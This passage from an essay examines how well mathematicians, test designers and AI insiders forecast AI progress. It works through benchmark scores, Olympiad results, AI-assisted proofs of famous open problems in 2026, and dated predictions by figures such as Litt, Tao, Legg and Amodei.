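| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 99.9% on an adapted setup (September 2026) | About 6 months |

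These tests are well known because models mastered them, but others have lasted longer. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, was in use by March 2025. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's announcement of a new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 65 per cent as the best score. GPT-6 Astra itself scored 37.1 per cent on a genetics test and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating office work. So a low score in 2025 or 2026 didn't guarantee a high one soon afterwards, but it was no evidence that a high one was many years away.

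### FrontierMath and Terence Tao

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reports that mathematics professors, including Fields Medal winners, helped write them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check.

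The Fields medallist Terence Tao called the problems "extremely challenging". Creative Collaboration's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024) reports his view that, in the near term, only a real expert in the area or "a semi-expert like a graduate student in a related field", perhaps helped by a modern AI and algebra software, could solve them. He also expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years.

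Epoch AI had let Tao and Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, review parts of the benchmark. Its problems range from roughly school olympiad level to research level, so Tao's comments on the ones he had read may not apply to the easiest. He was not dismissive of AI in general. Two months earlier, he had compared o1 to a mediocre graduate student and thought one or two more rounds of improvement might make it as useful in research as a competent one. In interviews that Epoch AI published, he suggested that within about five years AI might help people develop proofs by translating mathematics into a form computers can check.

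Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25 per cent of FrontierMath. That result alone didn't prove Tao wrong, because o3 might have solved mostly the easier problems. Later scores proved him wrong by showing that, in less than two years, models working without a graduate student could solve nearly all of the set, including the hardest part.

Epoch AI had added Tier 4 to FrontierMath to make the benchmark last longer. In October 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, which corresponds to missing one of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists another headline from October 2025, that less than 70 per cent of FrontierMath was "within reach for today's models". As a forecast, this would have been wrong within a year.

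These scores have two weaknesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42 per cent of the problems because they contained errors. If many of the errors were in the official answers, some correct solutions had been marked wrong, and part of the later rise in scores came from the corrections. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions, including 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for testing in 2025. But GPT-5 Pro solved eight of those 48 in two runs, and five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, so access doesn't explain that result.

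### Right answers without proofs

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician and one of the people closest to FrontierMath, expected too much of o3. He was shocked by the news that it had scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath, and expected it to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad, at which the world's best school students write full proofs. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from March 2025, describes his reaction. Its author, an IMO silver medallist, had been just as alarmed.

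By then the author could try o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. OpenAI reported that it solved 32 per cent of FrontierMath when it could run code, yet as far as the author knew it couldn't solve any recent IMO problem. In one Hungarian competition problem, the task is to decide whether a grasshopper can visit every positive whole number exactly once using each possible jump length exactly once. Four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader had solved it, but o3-mini got the answer wrong every time the author tried.

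The author's main explanation was that a problem with a numerical answer usually needs less creativity than one that requires a proof. Someone who has seen enough such problems can often spot the main idea at once, and the remaining difficulty is calculation. FrontierMath's writers had tried to avoid this weakness, but the author had helped select problems for competitions of this kind and knew how hard that was.

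The training method may be another reason. Trial and error rewards what a program can check, and rewarding a model for a correct number does little to teach it to write a rigorous proof.

Differences in testing made the comparison even harder. When Epoch AI ran o3-mini on FrontierMath, it solved only 11 per cent of the problems. Glazer said that OpenAI's results came from much longer reasoning than users could get, and that the model was often good at using the extra time to correct itself.

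### From 5 per cent to gold in four months

In the spring of 2025, soon after the USA Mathematical Olympiad, researchers gave its six problems to several leading reasoning models. The problems call for proofs, which human experts marked. None of the models first tested earned more than 5 per cent of the points, but a newer Google model soon earned about a quarter.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental reasoning model had fully solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, earning 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

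The earlier test was fair, and its result was correct for the models it covered, but it was a poor guide to the next four months. Anyone who judged how far off a gold medal was by how badly those models wrote proofs would have made the mistake Yudkowsky describes. The scores couldn't show whether the models lacked mathematical ability or had too little training in writing proofs, and the second problem was much quicker to fix.

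Access to unreleased models also mattered. The models that won gold at the IMO had not been released, and none of the public models that other researchers tested on the same problems reached even a bronze medal. An outsider who tested the best available models that week could reasonably have concluded that gold was still some way off, even though project members had already seen a model achieve it.

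Glazer's forecast is harder to score. He was wrong about o3, but anyone who heard him in December 2024 and expected an AI to win gold at the next IMO would have been right. The forum post's author corrected his mistake but did not predict slow progress, calling the pace "very fast" and doubting that anyone could reliably predict how higher FrontierMath scores would carry over to proofs.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky had predicted

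The IMO results also settled one of Yudkowsky's own public forecasts. In November 2021 he had discussed the contest with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and competed in the 2008 IMO. Christiano set out their predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

Christiano gave a 4 per cent chance that, for at least one of the four International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be "able to solve the single hardest problem". For a gold medal, he wrote, "Maybe I'll go 8% on 'gets gold' instead of 'solves hardest problem.'" Yudkowsky had given at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for it to win gold. After seeing that the rules required the program to be open-source before the contest, he kept the same minimum for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".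 Christiano later treated the figure as exactly 16 per cent.

An AI did win gold, and a later comment reports that Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better, but only modestly. A common way to score a forecast is to take the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a lower score is better. Christiano scored 3.64 bits and Yudkowsky scored 2.64, and Christiano had said in advance that he would concede that one-bit difference. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's score would have been better by about an eighth of a bit.

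No AI solved the hardest problem as Christiano defined it. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In those cases he counted problem 3. The second exception applied in 2024, when Google DeepMind's programs earned a silver-medal score and solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and neither gold-medal model solved it. Christiano had correctly thought a solution unlikely, giving it a 4 per cent chance. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that question.

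Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, though odds on a public prediction market were much higher at the time. Christiano admitted that he was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate. He and the people who replied mostly discussed how specialised software might collect points. A geometry solver might handle one or two problems, and the software might earn the remaining points if the other problems happened to suit it. The silver-medal result in 2024 did depend partly on specialised software, but the gold medals in 2025 came from language models that wrote proofs in words, an approach they had hardly discussed.

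Christiano had also said that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to perhaps 40, and treat the result as evidence that his range of possible outcomes had been too narrow. That second lesson applies to Yudkowsky too, since he gave an 84 per cent chance to something that didn't happen.

### Puzzles that people find easy

The ARC tests are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, unlike FrontierMath, which is hard for almost everyone. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used puzzles that take people about five minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

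o3 managed 3 per cent. To the author of *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, this was a clear reminder that AI models "are not close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence. The post added that there was no reason to expect progress fast enough to get there within five years. In that year's public competition, the best of 1,455 teams reached 24 per cent, using a fairly small model. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 per cent. This doesn't refute the post's claim about general intelligence, but it does show that 3 per cent was weak evidence for it.

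Some of the improvement may have come from practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours in a puzzle, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. Developers can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, was meant to be much harder to practise for. It consists of small, unfamiliar computer games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with a typical person. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

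A commenter in an online discussion quoted Chollet as writing in February that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year" if large laboratories aimed at it directly. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on one setup and 62.7 per cent on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference comes from what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers already adapt such software to each model. ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with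 its own tools.

In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on the adapted setup. ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives its score on the standard setup as 70.3 per cent. Chollet's forecast was about five months too late if the adapted setup counts, but it could still prove right if only the standard one does.

ARC Prize was more clearly wrong about how models would play. Before the launch, its staff guessed that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as people. The staff disclosed the mistake themselves, which test designers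 rarely do.

### From test scores to research

ARC Prize doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra as artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, while much of what people do has neither. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, made a similar point the day after the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive but expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

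Mathematical research is harder than the FrontierMath benchmark partly because nobody knows the answer in advance, or even whether existing methods are enough to find it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a collection of unsolved problems, notes that even the most impressive AI results until then had applied known techniques. It adds that a list of successes doesn't show how many important problems AI has failed to solve.

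In September 2026 Epoch AI began testing models on 68 significant problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. Each model had a fixed budget to prove or disprove them. GPT-6 Astra, which had just solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, settled two. That is a very low score for a benchmark, but no mathematician had been able to solve either problem.

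## Open problems in mathematics, 2025 to 2026

That score gave little indication of how quickly AI models were settling other open problems. Between August and November 2026, they settled hundreds, including the most famous in mathematics. Several mathematicians had said beforehand how far off they thought such results were, and one of them, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, had bet money on his prediction.

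### From ten problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In April 2026 no single AI result in mathematics was yet a "world-beating breakthrough", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The successes were smaller. In February, for example, mathematicians set teams ten research-level questions to solve with AI in a week, and the models solved more than half. In May one of OpenAI's models disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) describes this as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

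On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. One is a tighter limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with many dimensions. Another disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, under which mathematicians could reconstruct certain groups from an algebra built out of them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The model also translated each proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

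The next result, on 8 September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI's model proved that it need not, because the solution can break down in finite time if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, each worth $1 million. OpenAI formalized the whole proof in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the computing cost at $15 million or more and noted that the case without an outside force was still open. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster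 of New York University announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

On 6 October OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on about 9 per cent. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

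The most celebrated of the October results was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that this real part is always exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that it always lies between 1/8 and 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a band of any fixed width.

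The October result is much weaker than the full hypothesis. Mathematicians have a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number x. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error in that estimate to x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to x^(1/2). For the roughly 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, the October result allows an error of about 10^21, and the full hypothesis would allow only about 10^12.

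On 20 November Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity that looks much like the determinant of a matrix. A short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant, but not the permanent. Both proofs show that the number of operations needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size, but neither shows that it grows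 exponentially.

### Litt's bet

In March 2025 Litt was arguing online that people overrated what AI could do. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, disagreed, and the two made a bet. According to Be Giant's interview with Litt, *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu would win $750 if, by 2030, AI models could write number theory papers on their own that Litt judged to be as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Otherwise Litt would win $250. Litt's own statement of the bet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, adds that the papers had to cost about as much as human experts' work.

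At those odds Litt would break even if the models had a 25 per cent chance of succeeding, so he presumably thought the chance was lower. He had also said that models would probably be doing high-quality research within a couple of decades. These views are consistent, because a 25 per cent chance over five years implies a median time to success of about 12 years if the hazard rate is constant. The same assumptions give about an 8 per cent chance of success in the first 17 months.

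In July 2025, just after AI models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof came 16 months later. Litt's answer was still correct as worded, because nobody in July 2025 could point to clear signs of such a proof. He also allowed that the remaining obstacles might soon be overcome, or might already have been. But readers could easily have taken "obviously not" to mean "not for a long time", much as newspaper readers in 1933 took Rutherford's "moonshine". Yudkowsky described this situation, in which a careful and well-informed person sees no sign of a breakthrough that is little more than a year away.

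In February 2026 Litt wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. He had been moving his predicted dates earlier for a year, but thought he had been "not correctly calibrated as to the capabilities of existing models". He said this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. Part of his forecasting mistake, then, was underestimating tools that already existed.

He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI published its ten results. He judged that no model had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon. The quasi-Riemann proof, a result in number theory, probably met the standard of quality two months later. Leech and colleagues call its significance unprecedented. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says of one of the October proofs that a human would have received "an instant Fields Medal,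 no questions asked". But OpenAI went beyond its usual procedure to obtain the quasi-Riemann proof, so it may have cost far more than an expert's work.

Litt gave the event somewhat less than a 25 per cent chance, so the fact that it happened is by itself only weak evidence of bad judgement. The fact that it happened so early is stronger evidence, because the assumptions above imply that he gave such an early result at most an 8 per cent chance.

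### The skills that machines did not need

Litt has explained why he thinks he was wrong. In 2025 the models already knew far more mathematics than any person. A human who knew that much would almost certainly be doing very good research, and the models weren't, so he concluded that they lacked other abilities that research requires. He expected the models to take a long time to gain those abilities, but they gained some much more easily than he had expected. Others turned out to be unnecessary because the models' strengths made up for what they lacked.

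An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters that some abilities were unnecessary. Suppose that models lack five abilities a human researcher uses, and that they have an even chance of gaining each one by 2030, independently of the rest. The chance that they gain all five is about 3 per cent. If only two are needed, the chance of success is 25 per cent.

Litt had also imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In August 2026 he thought this was definitely false, and that the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". In his February statement he had asked whether a model could make an interesting new definition or ask the right question. The bet didn't require a model to do either, as long as its papers were good enough.

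Litt's mistake differs slightly from the one Yudkowsky describes. Yudkowsky's scientist asks how hard it would be to reach the goal with today's tools, and an estimate made that way will at least shorten as the tools improve. Litt, by his own account, asked what a person needs in order to reach the goal and which of those things a machine still lacked. His kind of estimate may not shorten, because a machine can reach the goal while still lacking many of the skills a person would need. The designers of the Winograd schemas made a similar assumption when they supposed that a machine would need common sense to solve them, as did David Levy when he supposed that a Go program would need knowledge that experts could put into words.

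Litt's explanation may leave something out, since he gave it after the event. The obstacles he had listed in July 2025 were mostly familiar weaknesses of the AI systems of the time, so relying on them was close to judging by current tools. The systems had trouble with long documents, long-term planning and consistency, and developers lacked training data and clear ways to reward good research. Yudkowsky's argument also covers the abilities that came more easily than Litt expected, because Litt could see what was missing but had no reliable way to tell how hard it would be to supply.

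### Surprise at the speed and surprise at the answers

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short responses from mathematicians in the days after the October release. Xiaolei Wu found that the list covered almost all the major open problems in group theory, and had expected such a day to come "maybe something like one year later". Tim Santens had considered the quasi-Riemann result "complete science fiction". Wu's error of about a year is small by the standards of this subject, while Santens seems not to have expected the result at all. Neither had recorded these expectations beforehand, and people with strong feelings were more likely to write in, so the collection can't show what a typical mathematician had expected.

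Some of the answers also surprised Wu. One paper proved that Thompson's group F is non-amenable. Wu had often tried to settle whether F is amenable with ChatGPT's help. Another paper disproved the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture. Wu found that answer less surprising, but was surprised by how it was proved.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson gives a clearer example of an unexpected answer. In 2007 he and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer could perform any operation quickly if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could, which was "the opposite of what most of us expected". The table below compares this with other questions on which Aaronson or Williams reported what specialists believed. The entry on matrix multiplication comes from Aaronson's post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), and the one on random data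 comes from *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

| Question | What specialists expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a quantum computer do any operation quickly with a suitable table of answers? | Most said no | Yes |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture, about the limits of approximate solutions, true? | They were divided | Yes |
| Can a computer with very little memory do without random choices? | Almost all said yes | Yes |
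| Are quantum computers vastly faster at yes-or-no questions about random data? | Most said no | No |
| What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | Many were sure it was 2 | 9/4 |
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Almost all said yes | Yes |

The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work grows with the size of the tables being multiplied. If the exponent were 2, doubling the length and width of the tables would multiply the work by 4. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling them multiplies the work by about 4.8, and with the method taught in schools, by 8. For decades, Aaronson had heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent is 2, but he had never seen a strong argument for it.

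The usual opinion was right on three of these six questions and wrong on two, and specialists disagreed about the other. Aaronson chose most of the examples because they interested him, so the proportions mean little. But the table does show that knowing the answer to a question doesn't help predict when it will be settled. For example, hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, although almost everyone believed it was true.

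A wrong belief about the answer could still affect forecasts of when a problem will be solved. Mathematicians who are sure that a statement is true will mostly try to prove it. If it is false, they will never succeed, and after decades of failure the problem will seem out of reach, even if a disproof is fairly close. Nobody has tested whether this happened with any of the problems OpenAI's model solved.

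Aaronson was even more surprised that anyone could prove that the exponent is greater than 2. Such a proof has to rule out every possible faster method, including those nobody has thought of. He had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science, which says that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The day after OpenAI's model proved it, he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". He gave no date, so nobody can score the prediction precisely.

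### The months before the Riemann proof

In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which the company called "an unreasonable challenge". Anthropic reported that Claude had failed, but Claude did improve a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

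The magazine had good reason to say so, because that percentage doesn't measure the distance to a proof. Even a proof that the share of such zeros approaches 100 per cent would allow exceptions, and a single exception would disprove the hypothesis. Still, the August result is striking because Anthropic, which had access to its own unreleased models, described the task as unreasonable about three months before one of its mathematicians completed it with Claude. The company's wording doesn't suggest that it expected success that year, though it wasn't making a forecast.

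The October result was a much stronger sign. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined anyone would prove it "without also getting RH". Expectations still stayed low. According to Williams, Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. On 19 November someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether it would be "several more years" before an AI proved the hypothesis. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and pointed to the October result. He woke the next morning to the news of Alpöge's proof, as he recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

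People further from mathematics did not clearly do better. Superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that someone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year, and prediction markets also put low odds on a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. But the superforecasters' figure covered less than four months, the time left in the year after the Navier–Stokes result, and a 10 per cent chance every four months adds up to 27 per cent a year. Someone who believed that figure would have been surprised by a proof in November but would have expected one before 2050.

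Yudkowsky responded to the proof by calling the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In the title of his 2017 essay he had denied that there would be any fire alarm, but he meant a signal that everyone would accept, and people didn't agree about what these results meant. Two months earlier, after the Navier–Stokes result, Aaronson had recalled that twenty years before, even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as the time to panic. He complained that people now responded to each such event by naming a later one.

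### Forecasts that were closer

Besiroglu took the winning side of the bet with Litt, but the bet is little evidence of what he expected. At 3-to-1 odds, it was worth taking if he thought AI had more than a 25 per cent chance, and he risked only $250. Litt recalls that Besiroglu expected high-quality AI research sooner than the couple of decades Litt had in mind. Besiroglu was a method expert. He co-founded Mechanize, which builds environments for training models by trial and error, so he had both reason to think that training could supply abilities the models lacked and a business interest in believing it.

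Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who was not a research mathematician, made an optimistic forecast about AI and mathematical research in July 2025. Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", but over the next 16 months events moved much closer to Schmidt's view than to Marcus's.

Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, an expert in the problem he was working on, changed his mind about AI models by using them. In October 2025 he spent about 12 hours over three days using ChatGPT on a problem that had been open for 42 years, which asked whether a widely used method for finding the minimum of a function always converges. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs that contained useful steps, and Ryu checked each one and kept what was correct. By the end of the three days he had proved a simplified version, and he solved the original problem a few days later. In Quanta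 Magazine's April article, he predicted "really, really impressive, substantial discoveries" with AI assistance within a year, or two or three model releases, and the first arrived within months. He based his prediction on how fast the models were improving, though by the time the article appeared he had joined OpenAI and had an interest in its success.

Tao's record is mixed. In February 2026 he said that progress was almost exactly on the schedule he had given in a June 2023 essay, *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (Tao, 2023). In it, he expected the AI of 2026, if people used it well, to be a "trustworthy co-author" for research mathematicians, assuming that developers would connect language models to proof checkers, internet search and algebra software. At the time, GPT-4 often wrote mathematics that sounded expert but was nonsense, so his forecast went beyond what existing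 tools could do.

By early 2026, Tao's forecast looked accurate. In a January paper, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and his colleagues reported that a Google model had given them an elegant, correct proof of a simple case, which showed them how the general argument should work. By the autumn, models were solving major problems without a human co-author, so Tao's description understated their ability by the end of the year. "Trustworthy co-author" could also describe several levels of ability. Still, he named a year three years in advance and was roughly right, which is not what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

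Tao also expected the FrontierMath problems to last several years and guessed 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis. The difference from his 2023 prediction may come from the kind of question. In 2023 he was predicting how useful a tool he had been using every day would become in general. His later estimates were about particular problems that he knew to be extremely hard for people.

### Whether mathematicians are a fair test

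Yudkowsky's claim is about scientists predicting breakthroughs in their own field. Predicting when an AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis largely requires knowledge of machine learning, and Litt could not have worked out from number theory how quickly the models would improve. He was in much the same position as the Go professionals before AlphaGo, so his mistake is poor evidence about how well AI researchers forecast AI.

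However, mathematicians do judge how far existing mathematics is from a proof in their own field. In March 2026 Tao told an interviewer that the Riemann hypothesis was prized partly because it seemed to require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. The paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. If that is accurate, much of what the proof needed was already in the literature, and number theorists who thought of the result as science fiction didn't know how close they were. Nobody can yet say the same of the full proof, which is so long and rough that mathematicians haven't worked out which of its ideas are new.

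The Navier–Stokes problem gives weaker support to Yudkowsky's claim. Many mathematicians had recently come to suspect the answer that OpenAI's model proved. The proof built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over the previous few years, and Alpöge and Buckmaster were already making progress with it. The specialists closest to the problem therefore had good reason to think a solution might be near.

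The fairest test of whether mathematicians can foresee breakthroughs may come from a proof written without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in a 900-page draft. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, and experts are still working through it. If it is correct, the proof was nearly finished while Tao was guessing 2050, and only the few people who had seen the draft could have known.

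## Insiders who forecast fast progress

Some insiders have spent years predicting that powerful AI would come soon. If absorption in the work always made researchers pessimistic, such people should be very rare. Several of them published dates, so we can compare their forecasts with what happened.

### Shane Legg's date

In December 2009 Shane Legg was doing research at University College London, in a unit that combined neuroscience and machine learning. He co-founded DeepMind the following year. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but gave an average of 2028 and was 90 per cent confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036.

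He reasoned partly from a graph of the speeds of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years. If the trend continued, they would reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020, so he thought computing power would no longer be the obstacle. The remaining problem was finding the right algorithms. Neuroscientists had evidence that the brain uses reinforcement learning, which programmers already understood fairly well. The cortex would be the hardest part to imitate, but he guessed that machine-learning researchers would have a good enough substitute within ten years.

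The hardware forecast was slightly too early, since the first supercomputer officially ranked at that speed appeared in 2022. Legg was less successful at predicting the methods. He listed several that might do what the cortex does, but today's leading language models use the Transformer, a network design from 2017.

A commenter, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be 90 per cent sure of such a narrow range when others with similar expertise disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had similar estimates, but conceded that his sample was probably biased. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would come after 2050. His 2009 range left only about 5 per cent for dates after 2036, so he had become less certain, though the middle of his forecast had not changed.

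At the end of 2011, Legg also predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple problems it hadn't seen before. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm, came close in 2022.

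Legg's main forecast is still open. He didn't define "roughly human level", and he predicted that sceptics would deny it had happened when it did, which makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. More recently he has defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he sees an even chance of reaching it by 2028, the same year as the average in his 2009 forecast.

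The scientists Yudkowsky describes keep postponing their predicted dates, but Legg's date stayed almost fixed. In 1999 he expected to wait about 26 years, in 2009 about 16, and when he gave his estimate for minimal AGI, only about two. He may still be wrong, but he wasn't just reporting how hard his work felt.

He also wrote in 2009 that most of the researchers he knew who were working towards general intelligence didn't mention that goal in their papers, because they feared other academics would call them cranks. If that was common, insiders as a group were more optimistic than their publications suggested.

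### Promises from company leaders

Dario Amodei, who had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, made the most precise forecast. On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code".

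The six months in Amodei's prediction ended in September 2025. In October, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its shared code base. A minority of teams had reached 90 per cent. That month Amodei said that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams". His original prediction referred to "the code" without naming a company, and Anthropic was the most favourable place to test it.

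Redwood Research interpreted his prediction as a 65 per cent chance of success within six months. The prediction failed, so he had given the actual outcome only a 35 per cent chance, which is a penalty of about 1.5 bits under the scoring rule used for the Olympiad forecasts. Someone who had given the prediction a 20 per cent chance would have scored 1.2 bits better, slightly more than the margin by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

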